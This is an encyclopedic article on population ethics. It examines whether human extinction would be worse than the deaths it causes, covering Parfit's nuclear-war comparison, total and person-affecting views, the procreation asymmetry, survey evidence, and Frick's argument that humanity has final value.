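# Would human extinction be worse than the deaths it causes? Person-affecting views and population ethics

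## Parfit's comparison and the argument from future lives

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity, whether through a violent catastrophe or because people stop having children. Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed all living people would be terrible for them. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of later generations would make it worse. This is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The answer affects how much a society should spend on preventing extinction rather than disasters that leave survivors.

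Much of the modern discussion goes back to the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to find the difference between peace and the 99% war greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit himself believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

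Parfit's reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. A war that kills everyone would end that history, whereas a war that leaves 1% of people alive would only interrupt it, provided the survivors rebuild.

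Parfit thought that two groups would share his judgement, for very different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would count the happiness of all the people who would never live. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, by which Parfit meant the advance towards a wholly just world community. They would think extinction so bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which lie in future centuries. Parfit himself thought that the field with most left to achieve was ethics pursued without religion.

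These grounds can support different conclusions. A thousand contented generations that discovered nothing new would satisfy a utilitarian but disappoint someone who values science, while a single century of great discoveries might do the reverse. The appeal to happiness is easier to quantify, and most of the technical argument has focused on it.

### The total view in numbers

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life worth living is one whose good outweighs its bad for that person, and it gets a positive number; a life with more bad than good gets a negative one. According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if the sum of welfare over all lives ever lived is greater. For N people with welfare levels w₁ to w_N and an average level Q, the value of an outcome is

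V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = N × Q.

The introductory article *Population Ethics* illustrates the formula with a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5. Each contains 1,000 units of welfare, so the total view ranks them as equally good. The total view therefore implies that people can improve the world either by making existing lives better or by adding new lives worth living, and that a unit of welfare gained either way is equally valuable.

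Suppose that 8 billion people are alive before Parfit's wars, that 100 billion happy lives would follow if anyone survived, and that each death and each unlived life counts as a loss of one unit. The war that kills 99% causes a loss of 7.92 billion units. Killing the remaining 80 million people adds a loss of 0.08 billion for their deaths and 100 billion for the lives that never begin. This additional loss of 100.08 billion is over twelve times the loss from the 99% war. If only the deaths counted, the 99% war would instead be 99 times worse than killing the remaining survivors.

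Parfit's ranking can hold even if an unlived life counts for less than a death. Suppose it counts for a fraction k of a death. Going from near-extinction to extinction is then the greater loss if, in billions, 0.08 + 100k is more than 7.92, which is true when k is above about 0.08. Someone who thinks an unlived happy life matters a tenth as much as a death should therefore side with Parfit on these figures, and a future much larger than 100 billion lives would push the threshold close to zero. Holders of person-affecting views give unlived lives no weight, so they should not side with him however large the future is.

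The ranking is more sensitive to the chance of recovery. If the survivors of the 99% war rebuild with probability p, and unlived lives again have full weight, the expected loss from that war rises to 7.92 + 100(1 − p) billion lives, because the survivors might not rebuild. The further loss from killing everyone falls to 0.08 + 100p billion. The two are equal when p is about 0.54. Someone who gave 80 million scattered survivors less than an even chance of rebuilding could therefore accept the total view and still think that the 99% war causes a greater loss than the further step of killing everyone.

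### Extinction without killing

Nuclear war is a poor test of whether extinction is bad in itself, because it would also cause billions of violent deaths. In the 1970s, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case that separates the two. Everyone now alive takes a drug that makes them infertile but so happy that they do not mind being childless. Nobody dies early, and the present generation is the last. The question is whether it would be wrong to take the drug.

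Suppose the drug doubles the welfare of 8 billion people, a gain of 8 billion units, but prevents 100 billion happy lives worth one unit each. On the total view, the outcome is 92 billion units worse than if people had gone on having children. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whom Parfit cites on the destruction of mankind, considered a similar peaceful case. He saw nothing wrong with celibacy as such, but he thought that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, the greatest of conceivable crimes.

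Parfit later imagined a similar case, in a paper that appeared after his death, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. In a talk on the same example, he said that, given what our successors could achieve, "it would be very bad if there were no future people". Because everyone in the example lives so long, early death cannot explain why this outcome would be bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, makes the same point with the opposite case, noting that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time, but that others will survive them.

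Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of extinction, sorts the possible responses by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On equivalence views, how bad extinction is depends only on how it comes about, so it is very bad if people die in agony but not bad at all if everyone happily takes Glover's drug. On further-loss views, what is lost afterwards also makes extinction bad. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them still condemn killing, and David Benatar, the best known, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children.

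One can picture the disagreement as a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of people it kills. Nearly everyone in all three camps agrees that the line rises with the number of deaths. At the last death, it levels off for the equivalence theorist, jumps for the further-loss theorist and drops for the pro-extinctionist. In his comparison, Parfit claims that the jump is enormous. But the further-loss camp includes people who regret that science would be left unfinished as well as people who count the lost happiness of future people.

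### The Argument from Additional Lives

Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends humanity's survival on other grounds, has reconstructed the reasoning from future happiness under the name of the Argument from Additional Lives. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Other things equal, the world is better if it contains more lives worth living.
2. Other things equal, the longer humanity survives, the more lives worth living there will be.
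3. So, other things equal, the world is better the longer humanity survives.
4. Other things equal, people have moral reason to make the world better.
5. So, other things equal, people have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives for longer.

Step 1 is weaker than the total view. A person can accept it while also caring about equality or beauty, and without believing that welfare simply adds up. Mogensen counts Gregory Kavka, writing in 1978, among the philosophers who explain the importance of preventing extinction in this way. Kavka supports the step by arguing that most people's lives are, on balance, good for them, which is some reason to think it good if more such lives exist.

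Frick includes the phrase "other things equal" because humanity's survival might make the world worse overall even if it added happy people, for instance by greatly increasing animal suffering. He sets that possibility aside, as most defenders of the argument do.

The best-known problem for step 1 is a result that Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, at 100 units each, have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, have two trillion, so the total view ranks their world as better. Parfit (2016) compared this larger sum to a vast heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each. *Population Ethics* surveys several replies from defenders of the total view. Some argue that intuition is unreliable here, because people cannot grasp such large numbers and forget that a life barely worth living is still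 good for the person who has it. Some accept the conclusion. Others point to proofs that no theory of population can satisfy every attractive principle at once, so rival theories must also give up at least one.

Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit also discussed what he called the Simple View, on which each life worth living is good in itself and the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. This is close to step 1. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, a study of Parfit's late work, Beard and Kaczmarek explain that someone who holds the Simple View can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by denying that enough small goods must outweigh a fixed number of great ones. Mogensen describes a way to deny this, in which each life gets a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods such as artistic creativity and the second for lower pleasures,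 and any advantage in higher goods settles the comparison. A population at (100, 0) is then better than a population of any size whose members have no higher goods.

The argument about extinction still holds under this repair, because another generation at (100, 0) still makes the world better. The Repugnant Conclusion is a serious objection to adding up welfare on a single scale, but a much weaker one to the idea that a long future of very good lives would be worth having.

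### Whether the future would be good

Step 2 requires future lives to be worth living, but a defender of the total view needs the stronger claim that the good in those lives outweighs the bad. This claim can be false even if most future people have lives worth living. If 90 billion of the 100 billion future people live at +1 and the other 10 billion live at −10, the sum is −10 billion. Going from near-extinction to extinction would then add 80 million deaths but prevent 10 billion units of net misery, so on the total view the war that kills everyone would be better than the war that kills 99%.

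In 1984 Parfit hardly discussed this possibility, and he returned to it later with some hesitation. Parfit (2011), in *On What Matters*, wrote that he was "inclined to believe" that the past had been worth it, in the sense that happiness had exceeded suffering. He also wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen calls the discussion brief and inconclusive, and observes that "might" falls far short of "will". In the posthumous paper, Parfit allowed that the pessimists' case against having children had been "fairly plausible" in earlier centuries. He answered that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering, which leaves open whether they would do so. Still, Parfit (2017), in the third volume of *On What Matters*, wrote that what now matters most is how we respond to the risks to humanity's survival, and that life "can be wonderful as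 well as terrible".

Animals make the calculation harder. In 2007 farmers in the United States raised nearly 9 billion broiler chickens, and many people believe that these birds have lives not worth living. The philosopher Todd May has argued that, because of the torment humans inflict on animals, we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Mogensen considers wild animals, whose numbers fall as human activity spreads; land vertebrate species declined by an average of 28% over some forty years. If most wild animals have lives barely worth living, a defender of the total view who measures welfare on a single scale might have to prefer an Earth without people and with far more animals, which is a less hypothetical version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If most wild animals have lives not worth living, the same calculation favours human survival. Nobody knows which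 supposition is true, so the total view's verdict on extinction depends on very uncertain forecasts and welfare estimates.

### What lay people think

Parfit guessed what most people would think without testing it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left out the nuclear war, and had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

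The researchers randomly assigned their main sample of 1,251 British participants to five versions of the task. In the control version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be the greater one. Another version replaced humans with zebras, and a third described a catastrophe that made people sterile but killed nobody. In a "salience" version, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe but none after extinction. In a "utopia" version, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would go on for a very long time in a world better in every way. The researchers then repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who regarded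 reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Share who judged the step from 80% to 100% the greater | Control | Zebras | Sterilisation | Salience | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

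Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, and the differences in answers between versions of the question give this explanation some support. A short reminder about the future doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit. But half of the reminded British participants and about 60% of the reminded Americans still disagreed, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation. The sterilisation version comes closest to Glover's drug, although nobody in it chooses to be childless. Replacing the killing with sterilisation made a clear difference in Britain, but in the United States the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

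The large effect of the utopia version is harder to interpret. Besides describing a happy future, the text said that humanity was certain to recover from the 80% catastrophe, which the control version left open. It also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have changed their answer because of the certain recovery or the lost culture rather than the happiness of future people. In a summary for general readers under the same title, Schubert (2019) concluded that lay views on the question may be relatively unstable.

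Other answers suggest that many people do not hold step 1 of the Argument from Additional Lives. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, although 78% of the same people called human extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys in the United States and China, in which 66% to 70% of participants considered extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome. On average, participants thought it bad whether or not it involved suffering. An equivalence theorist could agree, since even a painless death can harm the person whose life it cuts short, and most participants had in mind a catastrophe that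 killed everyone. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress is much closer to Parfit's appeal to science and the arts than to his appeal to the sum of happiness.

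## Person-affecting views and the asymmetry: is an unlived life a loss?

The Americans surveyed by Schubert and colleagues were, on average, close to neutral about whether a new happy person makes the world better. Many philosophers defend that neutrality. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". His slogan sums up person-affecting views, which hold that, other things equal, we have no moral reason to create people just because their lives would be good. When a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off. If all couples decided the same way, humanity would end, and the lack of descendants would still have made nobody worse off.

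### Which people count

In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT, 2024) traces neutrality to two claims. The first is that an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing. If it could, never existing would be worse or better for someone who does not exist. Together, the two claims imply that adding a happy person, with no effect on anyone else, does not make the world better. Unfortunately, they also imply that adding a miserable person does not make it worse.

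Person-affecting views differ over whose welfare matters. As Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, this can depend on when people exist or on whether they will exist whatever we do. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will leak in two hundred years. If only present people count, the leak does not matter. If everyone who will exist whatever we do counts, the leak matters to the extent that it harms people who would have existed even if the government had stored the waste safely.

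Other person-affecting views count the misery of people who might never exist, but not their happiness. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named this pattern the Asymmetry. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to start a life that would be worse than no life at all, but no reason, "or only a relatively weak" one, to start a life because it would be worth living. Later definitions, including McMahan's own, tend to leave out the weak reason. In terms of outcomes, adding a miserable life makes things worse, but adding a happy life does not make things better.

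McMahan showed that Narveson could not get both halves of the asymmetry from the claim that conception neither benefits nor harms a child, because that claim also implies that conceiving a miserable child isn't wrong. A principle that works better is that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone with a complaint. A miserable child has a complaint about being conceived, and a happy child who is never conceived doesn't exist to have one. But Narveson would then have to accept that conception can harm someone.

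All these views condemn a violent extinction. On the figures used for Parfit's wars, killing everyone causes a loss of 108 billion units on the total view and 8 billion on a person-affecting view. Glover's drug, which makes everyone happier but infertile, is a pure gain if we count only present people, or only people who will exist whatever we do. On the asymmetry, preventing the misery of people who would otherwise have been born also counts in the drug's favour.

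In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar position from contractualism, which judges acts by the objections that individuals could reasonably raise to them. On this view, the pain or death of existing people is a reason against extinction, and so is psychological trauma. Neither the loss of civilisation nor the fact that millions of people would never be born is a reason against it. Trauma could make a real childless extinction wrong even if nobody died early, but Glover's case excludes trauma by stipulating that everyone is content.

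### Lives and promises

Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to explain why possible misery counts when possible happiness does not. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on those people existing, and that it is a mistake to think of welfare as something to promote. Our reasons to keep promises are similarly conditional on our having made them. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them.

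On Frick's account, there is a standard for each possible person: "if she exists, her life goes well". A happy life meets the standard, and so does her never existing. Only a bad life violates it, so creating someone whose life will certainly be miserable is like making a promise one is certain to break. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the account but find it more plausible than earlier ones.

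The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that promises are a bad model for people. Breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one is merely not bad, so making a promise can't make things morally better. If the same were true of creating people, a utopia would be no better than a barren rock, and Chappell thinks this view disrespects the value of humanity.

Chappell also thinks the argument assumes its conclusion. Frick allows that a person who does not exist can give us a reason to avoid a world in which she would be miserable, because she exists in that world. By the same logic, she could give us a reason to bring about a world in which she would flourish. Frick considers only reasons to avoid worlds and gives no argument for leaving out reasons to bring them about.

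The comparison with promises shows that the asymmetry is coherent, since most people accept the same pattern for promising. But it leaves open whether lives follow that pattern or are more like friendships, which many people think are worth starting as well as keeping up.

### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome has argued that neutrality fails when we compare more than two outcomes. Mogensen presents the argument with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Each outcome is a pair of welfare levels, Afryea's first, and Ω means that the person never exists.

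Suppose neutrality means that adding a life worth living leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. Then (5,5) is exactly as good as (5,Ω), which is exactly as good as (5,6). So (5,5) is exactly as good as (5,6). That is very hard to believe, because the same two people exist in both, and (5,6) is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea.

Defenders of neutrality can say instead that the larger and smaller populations are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equally good. Both (5,5) and (5,6) can be incommensurate with (5,Ω) even though (5,6) is better than (5,5). But now compare (5,Ω), (5,1) and (4,4):

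- (4,4) is better than (5,1), because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally.
- (5,1) is not worse than (5,Ω), by neutrality.
- So (4,4) is not worse than (5,Ω). If it were, (5,1) would be worse than (5,Ω) as well.

Yet (4,4) differs from (5,Ω) in only two ways. Afryea loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Beom-seok gets a life worth living, which is supposedly neutral. Broome calls this sort of neutrality greedy, because the neutral addition cancels a real loss. Greedy neutrality also undermines the appeal of Narveson's slogan. People who like it hope to ignore changes in population size when deciding what to do, but they cannot ignore additions that cancel other people's losses.

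The cancelling can go very far. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, extends Broome's objection to critical-range views, on which additional lives are neutral if their welfare falls within a certain band. To compare two populations on such a view, we subtract a critical level in the band from each person's welfare and add up the results. One population is better only if its total is at least as high at every level in the band. If the band runs from 0 to 2, ten people at +100 score 1,000 at level 0 and 980 at level 2, while ten people at −100 score −1,000 and −1,020. Adding 2,001 people at +1 to the happy ten lowers their score at level 2 to −1,021, because each added person counts as −1 at that level. The happy population is then no longer better than the ten people in agony, although everyone in it has a life worth living.

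Frick at first accepted that neutrality is greedy. In 2017 he rejected the principle that a bad change and a neutral change must together be bad. By 2022 he held that the ranking of outcomes depends on which options are available. If the only options are (5,Ω) and (4,4), then (5,Ω) is better, as Afryea's loss in (4,4) suggests. If (5,1) is also available, choosing it would be unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4, and that injustice makes (5,1) worse than (5,Ω). The argument that neutrality is greedy then fails, because it depends on (5,1) not being worse than (5,Ω).

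Mogensen objects that the outcomes might arise naturally, without anyone choosing between them. There would then be no injustice to appeal to, and the original argument would succeed. It is hard to see why Afryea's loss should make (4,4) worse than (5,Ω) only when someone chooses between them.

### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Nils Holtug has argued that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. He imagines people deciding whether to carry on the human race or have no children. A few of the billions of people they could create would surely be miserable. Their misery counts against creating them, but the happiness of the others doesn't count in favor, so it seems better to have no children. If 99 billion future people would have a welfare of +1 and one billion a welfare of −10, that future is worth +89 billion on the total view. If only the misery counts, it is worth −10 billion,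 and any future with even one miserable person has a negative value.

Greedy neutrality is a problem in Broome's cases, but here it gives defenders of the asymmetry a reply to Holtug. His argument treats the happy lives as zeros in a sum, and so assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad. Mogensen points out that people who believe in neutrality already have good reason to reject that assumption. He adds a third person, Csaba, and compares (5,Ω,Ω), (5,1,1) and (5,−1,5). Plausibly, (5,−1,5) is better than (5,1,1), because Csaba gains four units while Beom-seok loses two. By neutrality, (5,Ω,Ω) is not better than (5,1,1). So it is not better than (5,−1,5) either, even though the latter adds a miserable life and a happy one.

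The reply's weak point is the trade between Csaba and Beom-seok. The reply applies to the future of 100 billion people only if one prefers that future to one in which the same people all live at +0.1. The first future has far more total welfare, but one billion people fall from +0.1 to −10. Someone who thinks that mild happiness for many cannot justify misery for a few will reject this trade, so Holtug's objection still applies to them.

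Even where the reply works, it shows only that survival is not worse than extinction. Neutral additions can cancel gains as well as losses. By neutrality, (5,5) is not better than (5,Ω). Since (5,5) is better than (6,1), (6,1) cannot be better than (5,Ω) either, even though Afryea gains a unit. Mogensen therefore warns that the neutral lives of future people might cancel any other value that humanity's survival has.

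Tomi Francis uses a case with the same structure to argue that neutrality is false. In it, a hundred people already exist and ten billion more could exist.

| Outcome | The hundred | The ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Ω |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because the hundred gain and the newcomers are all happy. C seems better than B, because the hundred lose one unit each while ten billion people gain 59. So C is better than A, which differs from it only by lacking ten billion happy lives. A defender of neutrality could say that B is unjust to the newcomers when C is available, as Frick says of (5,1). But in B the newcomers live as well as everyone else, and Thornley doubts that this kind of injustice should lead anyone to choose A, where the newcomers never exist and the hundred are worse off than in B.

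### The non-identity problem and Thornley's dilemma

A person-affecting theorist can give up the claim about which outcomes are better and say only that, other things equal, we may create happy people but do not have to. This avoids Francis's argument but not the older non-identity problem. Who comes into existence depends on when conception takes place, so any large policy eventually changes who is alive. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but gives trillions of people much better lives from two centuries on. Those trillions would not have existed without the policy, so it does not make any of them better off than they would otherwise have been. If morality is only about making particular people better or worse off, we have a reason to reject the policy and no reason to adopt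 it.

Thornley reduces the problem to a choice between creating Amy with a barely good life (welfare level 1) and creating Bobby with a wonderful one (welfare level 100). Either choice is permissible on narrow person-affecting views, but only creating Bobby is permissible on wide ones.

Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at 10. There are then three things that a narrow theorist could say, and none of them is attractive:

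- Creating Amy alone is still permissible. But creating both would be better for Amy, would give Bobby a good life and would make them equal.
- Creating both is permissible. But this cuts Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 for the sake of an extra mediocre life, and the case would look worse still if Bobby could have had 1,000.
- Only creating Bobby alone is permissible. But then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

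Thornley compares the last answer to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

Wide views avoid these problems because creating Amy instead of Bobby was never permissible. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, favoured wide principles, on which people can benefit from coming into existence. Frick's theory is also wide. When we choose between two possible people, he holds, we should create the one for whom we can better satisfy the standard her existence would bring with it. Chappell worries that a worm at 100% of its small capacity for welfare might then take priority over a person at 99% of hers.

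Thornley's objection to wide views splits the choice in two. Someone first decides whether to create Amy with welfare 1, and later decides whether to create Bobby with welfare 100. Considered separately, each decision is permissible either way. But someone who creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby produces the same outcome that was wrong to choose in the single choice.

If a wide theorist permits this sequence, it is permissible to pull one lever that creates Amy and another that prevents Bobby, one after the other in either order, but pulling both becomes wrong if someone ties the levers together. If the theorist forbids the sequence, whether a friend may have a child depends on the friend's past. It would be wrong for the friend to have a child whose life would be wonderful if the friend had once declined to have a child whose life would have been even better.

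Lukas Gloor, commenting on Thornley's post, replied that person-affecting theorists need not work out what is best for possible people. In his view, they can care mainly about people who exist or certainly will, and follow a few minimal rules about the rest, such as not having an unhappy child when they could have a happier one with almost no sacrifice. Many people think about parenthood in a similar way, but this reply doesn't answer the lever case. Still, Thornley's cases don't refute person-affecting views, because anyone who abandons these views to avoid them has to accept that, other things equal, it is wrong not to create happy people. Some will find that harder to believe than Morgenbesser's switch.

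### Whether a loss needs a loser

In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) now rejects the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy lives. He argues that a good life is good for the person who has it, even though it is not better for her than never existing. He calls this a noncomparative benefit. He thinks we have a reason to confer such benefits, but that it is weaker than the reason to benefit existing people by the same amount, and much weaker than the reason not to create misery. He concedes that this weighting may imply that creating enough people with lives barely worth living is worse than creating one person with a bad life.

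McMahan's paper on extinction itself was still unpublished in 2024, but Melinda Roberts (2025) describes its argument in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* The argument starts from Glover's drug, which in Roberts's version raises every living person's wellbeing from 8 to 10 but prevents a great many future lives at 10. If taking the drug makes things worse, it must be because of the people who will never exist. McMahan concludes that possible people matter for their own sakes and not just as contributions to a total, that they matter whether or not they ever exist, and that a good life benefits the person who gets it.

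Roberts agrees with all of this but denies that it makes extinction bad. McMahan also needs the claim that a person's loss counts against an outcome even if she never exists in that outcome. Roberts holds the opposite view, the loss distinction thesis, on which a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists there at some time. A miserable child's suffering counts against the outcome where she suffers, because she exists there. A child who would have been happy misses out on a good life only in an outcome where she never exists, so her loss does not count.

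Roberts's thesis is open to Chappell's complaint about Frick, since it gives an outcome no credit for the happiness of the extra people in it. But Roberts needs only to show that the thesis is a serious alternative, because McMahan's explanation is incomplete until he rules it out. To support the thesis, Roberts imagines holding a bobcat kitten and leaving it to suffer, and argues that breeding twenty happy kittens would not make up for that.

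In another argument, McMahan imagines that we can populate a distant planet, where many people would live at +10 and far fewer at −10. He argues that if only the misery counts, we must leave the planet empty, which seems wrong. Roberts replies that settling it is permissible because each possible person is much more likely to have a good life than a bad one. Parents may take a similar gamble for an existing child who would otherwise have a life at zero. Still, Roberts thinks the populated planet is the worse outcome. She therefore accepts in this case the kind of ranking that Holtug thought absurd and Mogensen tried to avoid, and defends settling the planet by distinguishing what is permissible from what is best.

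According to Roberts, McMahan ends his paper with a dilemma. If the reason to create well-off people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. Large numbers may soften the dilemma if weak reasons add up across people. A couple would then have only a slight reason to have a child, but 100 billion unlived lives would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive, even if each counted only a tenth as much as a death.

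## The value of humanity continuing

McMahan's dilemma is about how strong a reason we have to create people whose lives would be good. Someone who thinks we have no such reason can still hold a further-loss view if extinction would destroy something other than the happiness of future people. Johann Frick thinks it would destroy humanity itself, which he considers valuable apart from the welfare of its members. Other philosophers argue that the projects and sacrifices of past and present people can achieve their full value only if humanity continues.

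### Frick's argument from final value

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it brings about. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has this kind of value, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do. One can set out his Argument from the Final Value of Humanity in four steps:

1. Humanity has final value because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought and moral reasoning, its ability to create and appreciate art, music and science, and its sense of history.
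2. Valuing such a thing properly involves caring whether it goes on existing.
3. Humanity goes on existing only if new generations follow the present one.
4. So, other things equal, people have moral reason to ensure that new generations follow.

The reason in step 4 does not depend on any benefit to the people who would be born. It counts against everyone taking Glover's drug, because that would end humanity, but it gives a couple who decide against having a child no reason to change their minds. Frick can therefore agree with Narveson about individual births and with Parfit that extinction is a further loss. But he wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and accepts that the reason would presumably lose its force if our descendants had lives not worth living.

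The argument also supports having more generations, but not more people at one time. Ten successive generations of 8 billion contain as many lives as a single generation of 80 billion followed by extinction, so if everyone has the same welfare, the total view ranks the two histories as equally good. Frick prefers the longer one, because cherishing or protecting a thing does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. Mogensen thinks this explains why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but not to reach the largest population the Earth can support.

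Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds it unclear whether Frick means that we value humans or humanity. People who value the Great Sphinx of Giza can want it to last without wanting a second one. If valuing humans likewise does not commit us to making more of them, we may let the species die out, since the humans who now exist will die. Frick has told her he does not intend this conclusion. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old. Frick could accept this comparison. Someone who loves a forest has reason to replace its dead trees but no reason to plant the trees closer together. It remains unclear how many trees make a forest, but Frick needs only a rough minimum.

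It is harder to show that lasting longer is good in itself. In *A good exit*, Handfield compares a population the size of New York City's that soon dies out with one the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. Each life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history, and rejects the idea that human history has a proper length, as a human life might. Frick's defenders could reply that this comparison is made from outside time, while the last members of the larger population would have something valuable in their care and would be letting it end.

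Step 2 is also less secure if humanity's value lies in its achievements. Mogensen considers the view that average excellence matters rather than total excellence. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career as a filmmaker might have been a greater achievement if it had ended in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. By the same standard, a history of ten generations at 10 units of excellence each is better than the same history with a comfortable generation at 4 added to the end. To avoid this conclusion, Frick would have to locate humanity's value in its capacities rather than in how well each generation uses them.

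### Conserving humanity

Frick's argument resembles the conservatism of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. A museum that accepted this view would not destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Similarly, someone can want humanity to survive without treating it as a means of producing welfare, which another species might do more efficiently.

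Cohen thought his conservatism incompatible with always choosing the best outcome. Mogensen disagrees, because we could rank histories so that those in which valuable things last longer are better. But a ranking of this kind exposes Frick's argument to greedy neutrality, since Mogensen's warning that neutral lives can cancel gains applies to humanity's final value too. To see how, compare three histories in which the same 100 billion extra people either exist or do not:

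| History | Present people | Extra people | Humanity lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | 5 | Ω | 100 years |
| Long future | 5 | 1 | 100,000 years |
| Crowded century | 5 | 10 | 100 years |

By neutrality, the crowded century is not better than the early end. So if the crowded century is better than the long future, because the extra people each gain nine units, the long future cannot be better than the early end. Frick could deny that this gain outweighs 99,900 more years of humanity. But the extra people could have 1,000 units each instead of 10. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, note that Frick prefers a form of neutrality with no upper limit on how good the neutral lives can be, so he would have to hold that no gain in welfare, however large, outweighs those extra years. He could instead let the ranking depend on the available choices, as he did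 in 2022, or say that we can have reason to preserve humanity even if its survival is not the better outcome.

Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and would not have protected an unjust institution for the sake of its good features. Humanity may not pass this test. Robert Nozick argued in 1989 that humanity had lost its worthy status through the Holocaust, and concluded that it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen takes him to mean that humanity no longer deserves to be valued in the way we value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. On that reading, Nozick thought that extinction would once have involved a loss beyond the deaths it caused, but no longer would.

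Frick could answer that people who misuse the capacities in step 1 still have them, since even those who commit atrocities can recognise moral reasons. But this does not show that humanity is valuable on the whole, and conservatism supports a further objection to humanity. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. Someone who wants to conserve valuable species has reason to regret what humanity does to other species.

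### How much humanity's value weighs

Even if humanity is worth conserving, we would still need to know how much misery its survival can justify. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) raises this question as an objection to every view that counts some further value in addition to the welfare of future lives. He prefers the simpler view that the value of humanity's future is the sum of the welfare in it.

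Fanciullo imagines one future in which all lives are barely worth living and another in which all lives are barely not worth living. He expects his opponents to agree that the first is better than extinction and the second is worse. He then turns the first into the second by changing one life at a time from slightly good to slightly bad. If only welfare counts, the future stops being better than extinction when the good and bad lives balance. Anyone who also counts the value of humanity continuing must say that this happens at a different point.

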